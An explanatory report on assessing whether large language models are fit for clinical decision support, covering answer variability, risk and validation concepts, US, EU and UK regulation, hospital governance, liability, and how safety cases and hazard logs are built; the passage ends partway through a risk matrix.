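# Deciding whether a large language model is fit for clinical decision support: assurance, red-teaming and risk mitigation

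## What does it mean for a medical language model to be fit for use?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce answers in ordinary language. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on one. Clinicians now ask these models what might explain a patient's symptoms, which test to order next, and whether two drugs can safely be taken together. Software that gives clinicians such patient-specific information or advice is called clinical decision support, and simple forms of it existed long before LLMs.

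Assurance is the work of producing and checking the evidence someone needs to judge whether a system is safe enough for a given job. A test score alone is not enough, because a model that passes medical exams can be part of a product that gives dangerous advice, and a clinician can overlook good advice.

AI tools are already in wide use. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72% used AI for at least one purpose, up from 48% in 2024. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), gives a figure of 81%, but this includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%,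 up from 13% in 2024). Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. The survey covers all kinds of AI and relies on self-reports, so it does not show exactly how many physicians take advice from an LLM.

### What the model does, and why its answers vary

An LLM writes text one small piece at a time. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM's objective as repeatedly predicting the next most likely word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. Nothing in this process checks the text against the facts, which is why LLMs produce hallucinations, or false statements written as fluently as true ones. Many newer products look up documents or work through intermediate steps before they answer, which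 can help, but they still generate the final text in the same way.

The program usually picks the next piece of text at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose only two words can follow "the patient should", with "stop" at 80% and "continue" at 20%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, "stop" rises to about 94%, and at 2 it falls to about 67%. Near zero, the program almost never picks "continue".

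Lowering a model's temperature may not make its answers more consistent. *Bridging the gap* (Workum, van de Sande and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the setting had no significant effect on how consistently various LLMs performed clinical tasks.

Much of the variation is in the wording. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026), models small enough to run on modest hardware almost never repeated an answer word for word, but their answers to the same question scored 0.94 to 0.97 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is identical. This is only partly reassuring, because two answers can be very similar overall and still differ in one dose.

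A model's choice between two courses of action can vary less than the prose around it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave each case to twelve models ten times each and measured the spread of each model's decisions as entropy, which is 0 when all ten agree and 1 when they split five to five. Eleven of the twelve models had a median entropy of 0. The median for a panel of physicians was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of roughly 72 to 28. The models' figures measure each model's agreement with itself, while the physicians' figure measures agreement among many doctors. The models' decisions were no more variable on the cases that divided the doctors than on other cases, so a clinician who gets the same answer twice can't infer that colleagues would agree with it.

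A model can also answer consistently and be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five phrasings for 77 of 200 exam questions. Models can also change their answers when they should not. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) examined advice on whether patients could manage at home or needed a clinician, a test or a referral, before and after changes to how the case was presented. On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, the physicians' performance moved by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models' accuracy dropped substantially. So a tester has to repeat each question, reword it, and check the answers against a reference each time.

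Updating a model can also change its answers. Chang and colleagues found that for 81 of 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 responded appropriately but at least one later version did not. These models are old, and because each version gave only one response per prompt, some of those reversals may be due to chance. Still, a new version can be better on average and worse on a particular question.

### From drug alerts to open-ended advice

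A drug-interaction alert is a simple form of decision support. The software holds a table of drug pairs and shows a warning when a new prescription completes one of them. The same prescription triggers the same warning every time, and a tester can work through the table row by row. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls a model that behaves this way "locked". Its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines a locked model as one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. An LLM that samples its words at random does not meet that definition, even if nobody updates it.

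At the other end of the range, a clinician describes a patient and asks what to do. The answer may involve diagnosis, tests, drugs, referral and follow-up, and no table lists every correct answer. Workum and colleagues count any tool that assists with diagnostic or treatment decisions as clinical decision support, and separate it from administrative work such as drafting messages or summarising charts. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a chart summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can lead to the wrong prescription just as bad advice can.

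### One model in three roles

Suppose an LLM's only weakness is that it sometimes overlooks the effect of failing kidneys on insulin. Insulin stays in the body longer when the kidneys work poorly, so a dose that used to be right can push blood sugar dangerously low.

Suppose first that a clinician uses the model to summarise a diabetes guideline, and the weakness causes the summary to leave out a paragraph. No particular patient is involved yet, and the clinician can check the summary against the guideline.

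In another clinic, the model checks care plans that clinicians have already written, so the weakness results in a missing warning. The patient gets the dose the clinician chose and is no worse off than without the software, unless the clinician looked less carefully because the software was there, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

If the model were connected to an insulin pump and set the dose unsupervised, the same mistake would directly affect how much insulin the patient received, perhaps at night, with nobody to catch it before it caused harm. The FDA's glossary places such products on a spectrum from assistive AI, which only informs a human decision, to autonomous AI, which acts without human intervention.

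The model is the same in all three cases, so whether it is safe depends on the task. The users, patients and setting matter as well. A diabetes specialist may notice an omission that a newly qualified nurse would miss, and advice to repeat a blood test tomorrow is of little use where the nearest laboratory is a day's journey away.

The software around a model also affects its answers. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 patients' health questions to two GPT versions, three times each, through both the ChatGPT website and the programming interface (API) that researchers normally use for testing. With GPT-5.3, 76% of the website's answers asked the user for more information, against 54% of the API's. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, with 52% for the website and 77% for the API. The clinical content differed much less. For GPT-5.3, the overlap in the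 medical concepts mentioned was 0.615 between website and API, close to the 0.653 between repeated runs through the same one. But the study used single questions with no medical records, memory or earlier conversation, and a finished product would differ most from its bare model in those features.

Reliability also depends on a system's design. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares ways of building a system that judges how urgently a patient needs care. A design that searched the web changed its prediction between runs on 13 of 50 cases, while one that executed a clinical guideline step by step was right on all ten runs for 47 of the 50. An instruction that improves one product can also make another worse. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) added a prompt that encouraged complete recommendations. This helped general-purpose LLMs but worsened the results of clinical products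 that use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that they look up medical documents first and answer from them.

### An example tool and its intended use

The intended use of a system is the stated task, users, patients and setting for which its maker offers it and others judge it. An invented product will serve as the example from here on:

> The tool reads a primary-care clinician's draft note and plan for an adult patient and warns of possible errors before the visit ends. The clinician sees each warning and decides whether to change the plan. The tool does not order tests, prescribe drugs or advise patients directly.

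Given this wording, evidence from children or from intensive care would be of little use in judging the tool, and a clinic that let it send advice to patients would be using it for something nobody had assessed.

Imagine a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has a urinary infection. Her clinician's draft plan includes co-trimoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause serious bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect. The tool should warn the clinician about this interaction, but this time it doesn't.

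Here the *harm* is the bleed, and the *hazard* is the situation that could lead to it, a missing warning about a dangerous combination. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* describes how assessors look for hazards by taking each function of a product and asking "what if" it went wrong in various circumstances.

*Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the same two components, and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation adopted it word for word (AAMI, 2019). As a made-up example, suppose clinicians using the tool see 100,000 patients a year, and one draft plan in 2,000 contains an interaction of this sort. That makes 50 dangerous plans a year. If the tool misses one in ten, five go through without a warning, and if one in ten of those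 ends in a serious bleed, the clinics can expect one serious bleed every two years.

A *risk control* makes the harm less likely or less severe. The maker could run a conventional drug-interaction table alongside the LLM, so that the pair misses only one dangerous plan in a hundred. This would reduce the expected rate to one bleed in twenty years, provided that clinicians act on the warnings they see. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains, including cases that the table can't help with, such as a patient whose medication list omits the warfarin.

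ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but leaves the level to them, so the manufacturer has to decide whether, for example, one bleed in twenty years is acceptable. According to the standard, different parties will value the same risk and benefit differently. A safety case is the structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a particular system meets its criteria.

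### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, and the difference matters for LLMs. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) describes verification as objective evidence that the output of a development stage meets the requirements for that stage. Validation checks whether the software consistently meets the needs of its users and its intended use.

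Suppose the specification for the example tool requires it to flag every interaction on a list of 500 and to display the result within two minutes. The tool passes verification when a tester runs all 500 and finds that it meets both requirements. But if clinicians finish their notes as the patient is leaving, a warning that appears two minutes later comes after she has gone. The tool then fails validation, because its intended use was to warn before the visit ended.

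A maker that builds on another company's foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath the product, can't rely on that company's test results alone. The FDA's guidance makes device manufacturers responsible for showing that bought-in software works for their own intended use. In that guidance, which predates LLMs by two decades, the FDA already acknowledged that "a developer cannot test forever" and advised testing until there was enough confidence for the level of risk. With an LLM, that confidence has to cover answers that vary and questions that nobody thought to include in the tests.

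The word "validation" can mislead, because machine-learning researchers often use it for the stage where they compare and tune candidate models, before final testing. A developer who reports good "validation results" in that sense has not yet shown anything about the model's fitness for its intended use.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of medical AI slide between these claims, and evidence for one often gets presented as evidence for another:

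- The model knows medicine.
- The product gives safe advice.
- Clinicians decide better with it.
- Patients do better.

Exam results are evidence about a model's medical knowledge. Workum and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, correctly answered 87% of sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. Wu and colleagues describe the traditional knowledge tests as saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell good models apart. There is little dispute that current models have medical knowledge.

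Wu and colleagues tested the safety of systems' advice on 100 cases built from real consultations in which primary-care doctors had written to specialists. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, following the advice as given carried potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the advice left out something the patient needed. A five-option exam question can't reveal such omissions because it lists the right action among the options. Doing nothing, however, carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so following even the weakest system's advice was safer than taking no action.

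Finding out whether a model improves clinicians' decisions requires studying clinicians. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US physicians to write plans for some cases with an LLM and for others with conventional resources only. The plans were better with the LLM, but the physicians often left out good recommendations the model had given them, and their plans still scored below those produced by leading models alone. The quality of a product's advice is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the resulting decisions, since clinicians may ignore good advice or catch bad advice.

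That experiment could not show whether patients do better, because the physicians wrote plans for written cases and treated nobody. A better plan may not help if the patient can't afford the drug or the clinic never books the scan. For the example tool, the claim that patients do better would mean fewer bleeds, missed cancers and avoidable hospital admissions among people whose clinicians had the tool than among similar people whose clinicians did not.

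## Who decides, and what does the law require of them?

Several parties have to judge the example tool before it can warn anyone about warfarin. A developer trains the foundation model, and a maker builds the product around it. A regulator may review the product, a clinic decides whether to buy it, and a clinician decides whether to act on each warning. Their legal duties differ from country to country, and each party has access to only part of the evidence.

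### The model developer and the product maker

The developer of a foundation model knows what text the model was trained on, how it performed in the company's own tests, and when a new version will replace it, but usually knows little about the clinics that rely on it. US device law places no requirements on a developer that offers its model for general purposes only. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a line quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies take such products through FDA review.

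The maker therefore has to show that the finished product is safe while knowing little about its most important component. As a partial remedy, the FDA suggested in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, that a developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file on its model, which makers could refer to in their own applications. According to Innolitics, the file would cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported. The FDA also conceded that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. For now the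 maker's best protection is its contract with the developer, and Innolitics advises makers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on those models, with exceptions for some open-source models.

### The US test for staying outside device law

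In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is ordinarily a medical device. Congress made an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, for decision support that meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In paraphrase, the software must:

1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements;
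2. display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
4. enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not primarily rely on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current, non-binding interpretation of these criteria. The agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected one.

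The example tool reads a typed note, so it meets *criterion 1* as long as the note contains only words and single results. The FDA treats one laboratory glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It also counts software as a device if the software analyses five consecutive heartbeat intervals that are already in the patient's record. Clinicians may paste a column of glucose readings into a note, so the maker has to decide what the tool should do with it.

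A draft note easily qualifies as patient information under *criterion 2*, but the general medical information the software uses must also be reliable. The FDA's examples are peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and material independently verified to a similar standard. An LLM that answers from its training alone draws on a mixture of texts that nobody can list. The maker could probably show more easily that the tool meets the criterion if it looked up each interaction in the approved drug labelling.

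The FDA lists drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings to clinicians among the functions that meet *criterion 3*. Advice to patients does not meet it, and neither does "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive". The previous guidance, from 2022, treated software that offered a single recommendation instead of a list as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For instance, software may recommend one antibiotic for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

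FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the changes to this criterion as perhaps the most significant in the revision, and a bit confusing. They are confusing because the FDA still maintains that a specific output fails the criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation may therefore still legally be a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate, and the FDA can reverse that choice without a new statute. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

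*Criterion 4* is the hardest for an LLM to meet. The FDA recommends that makers tell clinicians what the software is for, which inputs it uses, and how it was developed and validated. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because the clinician can't tell which information from the record it considered, whether the development and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the result.

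For the warfarin warning, the tool could show the two drugs it found in the note and link to the labelling that describes their interaction. An LLM can also write out reasons for a warning, but this explanation is itself generated text and may not describe what actually produced the warning. The link is more useful because it lets the clinician check the claim without trusting the model.

The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A decision is not time-critical in this sense just because the visit ends in ten minutes. The choice of an antibiotic for a bladder infection, for example, can wait while someone reads a label. But if the note describes a man with chest pressure and sweating, and the draft plan is an antacid, a warning that he may be having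 a heart attack supports a time-critical decision. The FDA's examples of devices include software that identifies possible heart attacks from reported test results and software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis.

Device law can cover some of a tool's warnings and not others. In that case, the FDA assesses the device function. The maker can put the emergency warnings through review or leave them out, which is cheaper but deprives patients of the warnings they may need most.

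Criterion 4 also addresses wrong warnings better than missing ones. If the tool gives no warning about co-trimoxazole, the clinician has no recommendation to review. The FDA recognises this danger in its discussion of automation bias, but its detailed recommendations are mostly about how to explain the advice a tool does give.

The tool as described warns of possible errors of any kind, so it would probably fall under device law. A version that covered only non-urgent drug interactions, with a link to the labelling behind each warning, could probably stay exempt. After notice and a period for comment, however, the health secretary can bring an exempt function back under device law if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

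### Has the FDA cleared a device that uses an LLM?

The one candidate is UpDoc, a phone app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes and collects their blood glucose readings, meals and symptoms by text or voice. Public statements about it conflict. The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), classes it as a drug-dose calculator and dates the decision 23 December 2025. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the app's maker announced in June 2026 that it had obtained clearance for what it described as the first medical-device software with patient-facing LLMs. But in September 2026 a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative AI-enabled.

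The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc suggests how both statements could be made in good faith. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for adjusting them, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. A separate "Conversation Service" interacts with the patient. The summary does not use the words "language model". The FDA also approved in advance a plan for certain future changes, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

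Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* reaches a similar conclusion, based partly on a company patent that describes configuring an LLM for these conversations but leaves dosing to a clinical algorithm. So the FDA has cleared a product that its maker says contains an LLM, but nothing in the decision summary shows that the agency assessed medical judgements made by an LLM.

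The clearance also rests on less clinical evidence than the word may suggest. In the 510(k) process, a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, here an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. UpDoc's maker supplied usability studies and software documentation, and the FDA wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The lack of clinical studies may be reasonable for a calculator that applies a clinician's own rules. The maker of the example tool could not make the same argument, because that tool's LLM judges whether a plan is dangerous.

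Other generative products are at earlier stages. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has granted breakthrough designation to tools that draft radiology reports and to one that analyses pathology images. This status is for promising devices and is not authorisation. A pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies collect real-world data without the usual premarket authorisation. Most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", according to Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman.

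### The same warning in Europe and Britain

A drug-interaction warning that the FDA leaves outside device law is a medical device in the European Union. In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a medical device if one of its functions uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. European law has no equivalent of criterion 4, so explaining each warning well doesn't exempt the software from regulation.

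The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, classifies devices by risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The maker of the example tool would struggle to justify class IIa, because a bleed on warfarin can kill. In all three classes, the maker must present a clinical evaluation and get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess devices.

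The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. The provider must then manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, design for human oversight and explain the system to the organisations that use it. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Whichever date applies, the provider is already bound by device law but not yet by the high-risk duties.

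In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) looks first at what a company says its software is for. It said in 2023 that an LLM developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be a medical device, while a general-purpose model whose developer makes no medical claims is unlikely to be one. The MHRA has since tested regulatory approaches with real products in its AI Airlock programme, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

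The National Health Service in England also has its own safety standards for health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), both require a hazard log with the controls for each hazard, a clinical safety case, and continued monitoring and incident management. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation each need a Clinical Safety Officer, a suitably trained clinician who oversees this work.

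A clinic therefore can't rely on the maker's safety case alone. If its doctors usually finish their notes after the patient has left, that creates a hazard the maker may never have considered, and DCB0160 makes the clinic responsible for finding it.

Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, argues that the two standards assume that software always gives the same output for the same input. They do not specify how to show that an AI system's reasoning is intelligible or that its performance has stayed stable. Gigiu proposes filling this gap with techniques for explaining a model's outputs. The only illustration is a simulated sepsis system, so it is unknown whether such explanations would have revealed a real hazard.

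### What hospitals and clinics have to do

Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute at Duke University, points out that US health systems have ethical and legal obligations to identify and manage risks to patients. When a product falls outside medical device law, the clinic that buys it may be the first independent party to examine it. The most detailed expectations are in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, voluntary guidance that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies.

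Under this guidance, an organisation should put a named person with technical expertise in charge of AI, write policies for choosing and using tools, and keep its board informed. Before it buys the example tool, it should ask the vendor:

- how the vendor tested the tool for its intended use;
- whether the vendor will validate or adjust it on a sample that resembles the clinic's own patients;
- how the vendor looked for bias, and in which populations;
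- what risks and limitations the vendor already knows about.

The Joint Commission and CHAI also want contract talks to settle who will monitor the tool. The closer a tool is to decisions about care, the more often the organisation should check it. Vendors should report model changes that might call for an extra check, and staff should record AI errors in the same incident systems as other safety events. If patient data go to an outside company, the clinic must comply with federal privacy law, which usually means signing a specific agreement with that company.

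These are reasonable demands, but a small clinic would have trouble meeting the one on monitoring. Using the earlier made-up figures for the example tool, a clinic with 5,000 patients a year would see two or three dangerous plans in that time, and the tool would miss one about every four years. The clinic could not estimate the miss rate from so few incidents. It could instead run test notes with planted interactions through the tool, in line with the guidance's suggestion to compare outputs with known values, or pool its results with other clinics.

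Even large hospitals may not know which foundation model is inside a product they already use, or that the vendor has switched to another. Many healthcare organisations work from incomplete or outdated lists of their vendors, and vendors leave some AI-specific security risks unreported, according to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026).

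CHAI published more detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026 (CHAI, *Governance Playbook Spotlight*, 2026), and the Joint Commission launched a certification within days. The certification examines an organisation's governance, data management, control of bias, monitoring and training. It does not certify individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). A certified hospital can therefore still buy a poor tool, though it should be more likely to notice the tool's faults.

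Even voluntary standards can acquire legal weight. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, a law firm's briefing, suggests that certification may serve as evidence of responsible practice in litigation, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face closer scrutiny.

### Who answers for a harmful mistake?

Suppose the woman on warfarin has a serious bleed after the tool misses the interaction. In the United States she could sue the clinician for negligence, the clinic for how it selected and supervised the tool, or the maker for a defective product, mostly under state law. The clinician saw the patient and the note but could not have known how often the tool misses interactions. Not knowing this would probably be a weak defence here, because this interaction is well known and a careful colleague would have caught it. The defence would be stronger for an obscure interaction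 that the clinic had bought the tool to catch.

FDA review can affect lawsuits against a manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, protects a manufacturer from many claims under state law. Clearance through the 510(k) process generally does not, and the manufacturer of a product outside device law has no FDA decision to cite.

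The FDA's discussion paper made the dispute over responsibility public. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

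That argument is strong for the product itself, because only the maker can run thousands of test cases on each version and only the maker has a contract with the model's developer. It is weaker for local problems. A clinic can find out that its medication lists routinely omit drugs prescribed by outside specialists, but the maker has no way of knowing this.

Business groups worry more that regulation might hold products back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports judging risk by how independently a product acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But it objects to having that judgement automatically determine a product's regulatory route.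 It also wants the FDA to test performance on specific tasks instead of general "competency", and to develop its evaluation standards with industry.

The two sides come closest to a direct clash over the clinician's role. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to consider whether a qualified human reviews an output before it affects care, which could lower the risk rating of a product like the example tool. The clinician's review would then count in the maker's favour, while the providers are asking not to be responsible for evaluating these products. The review deserves that credit only if clinicians catch enough of the tool's mistakes.

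Hospitals also worry about the cost of supervision. In an earlier consultation in December 2025, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to focus oversight after deployment on higher-risk devices and to address the infrastructure and resources that monitoring needs, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, divides the work differently from either camp. She told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, which in her experience does not always happen, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

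The FDA decides which products may be sold and on what evidence, but courts and legislatures decide who pays for an injury. The agency has raised the idea of judging a device against a reference clinician, but Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how this would fit with legal liability.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. If the technology's complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely.

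## How is a safety case for a clinical language model built?

The NHS standards require a safety case from both the maker and the clinic. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. Regulators began setting goals and leaving operators to show how they would meet them, whereas previously they had checked whether operators complied with rules. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases after fatal accidents in the late 1980s.

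This division of labour suits LLMs because a regulator cannot write a rule for every wrong answer a model might give, but can ask the maker to explain why patients will be safe anyway and then check that explanation for flaws.

### The parts of the argument

A safety case has a single claim at the top. The claim must be specific enough to test, so the maker of the example tool might claim not just that it is safe, but that it is acceptably safe for warning primary-care clinicians, before the visit ends, of possible errors in draft plans for adult patients. Statements of context specify the version of the model, the clinics that will use it, and the level of risk that counts as acceptable. The author then divides the top claim into narrower sub-claims until each is small enough for a test report, a measurement or a study to support.

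Such arguments are usually drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York. Aftab (2025), in *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a York doctoral thesis, prefers it to prose because reviewers can check a diagram more easily. Each claim appears in a rectangle. A parallelogram between a claim and its sub-claims contains the strategy, which explains how the claim is divided, for instance hazard by hazard. Circles at the bottom identify the evidence, and rounded boxes at the side contain the context. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context.

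For the warfarin example, one rectangle might contain the claim "The tool rarely misses a dangerous drug interaction". Under it would be two more claims, "The tool finds both drugs in the note" and "The tool recognises the dangerous pair". A circle under the second of these would point to the results for the 500 interactions in the specification. An oval at the side would hold the assumption "The medication list is complete". *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated. A doctor who knows that the clinic's lists are often out of date can see that the argument fails at this assumption.

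A good safety case also includes the reasons for doubting it. Safety engineers call a doubt or counterargument to a safety claim a *defeater*, and *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in discussing medical devices. One defeater for the claim about recognition would be that the test notes were tidier than real ones. In GSN, answers to defeaters can go in a separate argument about how much confidence a step in the main argument deserves. A small black square, called an assurance claim point, marks the step and links to that argument. Habli and colleagues attach one to the list of hazards, because a claim that every listed hazard is under control gives little assurance if the list is incomplete.

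If the author has not yet supported a claim, a hollow diamond beneath it marks it as undeveloped.

### Finding the hazards

Aftab uses a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) to draw up the list. The analyst follows each piece of information as it passes from one part of the system to another and asks how it could go wrong, with five guidewords as prompts. For the example tool's warnings they might produce:

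- *Omission*: the tool gives no warning about warfarin and co-trimoxazole.
- *Commission*: it warns about a combination that is harmless for this patient.
- *Early*: it checks the plan before the clinician has added the antibiotic, and doesn't check again.
- *Late*: the warning appears after the patient has left.
- *Value*: it rightly warns about co-trimoxazole but suggests an alternative to which the patient is allergic.

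The analyst then works backwards to the causes. When a warning is missing, the *model* may have overlooked the interaction even though both drugs were in the note. The *data* may be incomplete, because a hospital clinic manages the warfarin and the primary-care record omits it. The *interface* may have listed the warning below six trivial ones. Or the cause may lie in the *workflow*, if the clinician chose the antibiotic as the patient was leaving and typed it in later. A better model would fix only the first of these problems.

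Workflow causes of hazards are easy to miss without observing clinical work. Habli and colleagues describe an analysis of how intensive-care nurses give drugs by infusion. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to go ahead and write the order afterwards. Software that required an electronic prescription first would enforce the procedure but delay the drug in an emergency.

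Guidewords can reveal serious hazards even in very simple software. One of Aftab's prototypes calculates a daily insulin dose for women with diabetes in pregnancy by multiplying body weight in kilograms by a factor, which is 0.9 in the last trimester. A woman who weighs 70 kg (154 lb) would get 63 units. If she types "154" and the software treats it as kilograms, she gets about 139 units, which could kill her even though the arithmetic is correct. Aftab therefore required the system to ask explicitly for kilograms and to read the values back before calculating. A similar prototype using HAZOP-UML, a related guideword method, would have been no use if the analysts had checked only the formula.

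A control against one hazard can also create another. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports tests of SmartGuideline, a decision-support tool that answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines and withholds an answer when it finds no relevant source. In 333 tests it produced no major hallucinations (those that could plausibly have misled a clinical decision), while the GPT model used for comparison produced six in 80. But SmartGuideline wrongly replied 35 times that it lacked the information to answer, which the GPT model never did. A hazard list that covered only false statements would have left out these omissions, which the maker later worked to reduce.

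LLMs can help draft hazard lists. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering and found that the models quickly produce useful candidates but miss rare hazards and repeat themselves. Analysts most need help with rare hazards, so a model's list is a starting point for a workshop with clinicians and can't replace one.

### Scoring the risks

The hazards go into a hazard log, which the team keeps for as long as the product is in use. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requirements call for a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. Each entry gets a severity, usually for the worst plausible outcome, and a likelihood. A matrix combines the two into a rating. This is the NHS version that Aftab uses:

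| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
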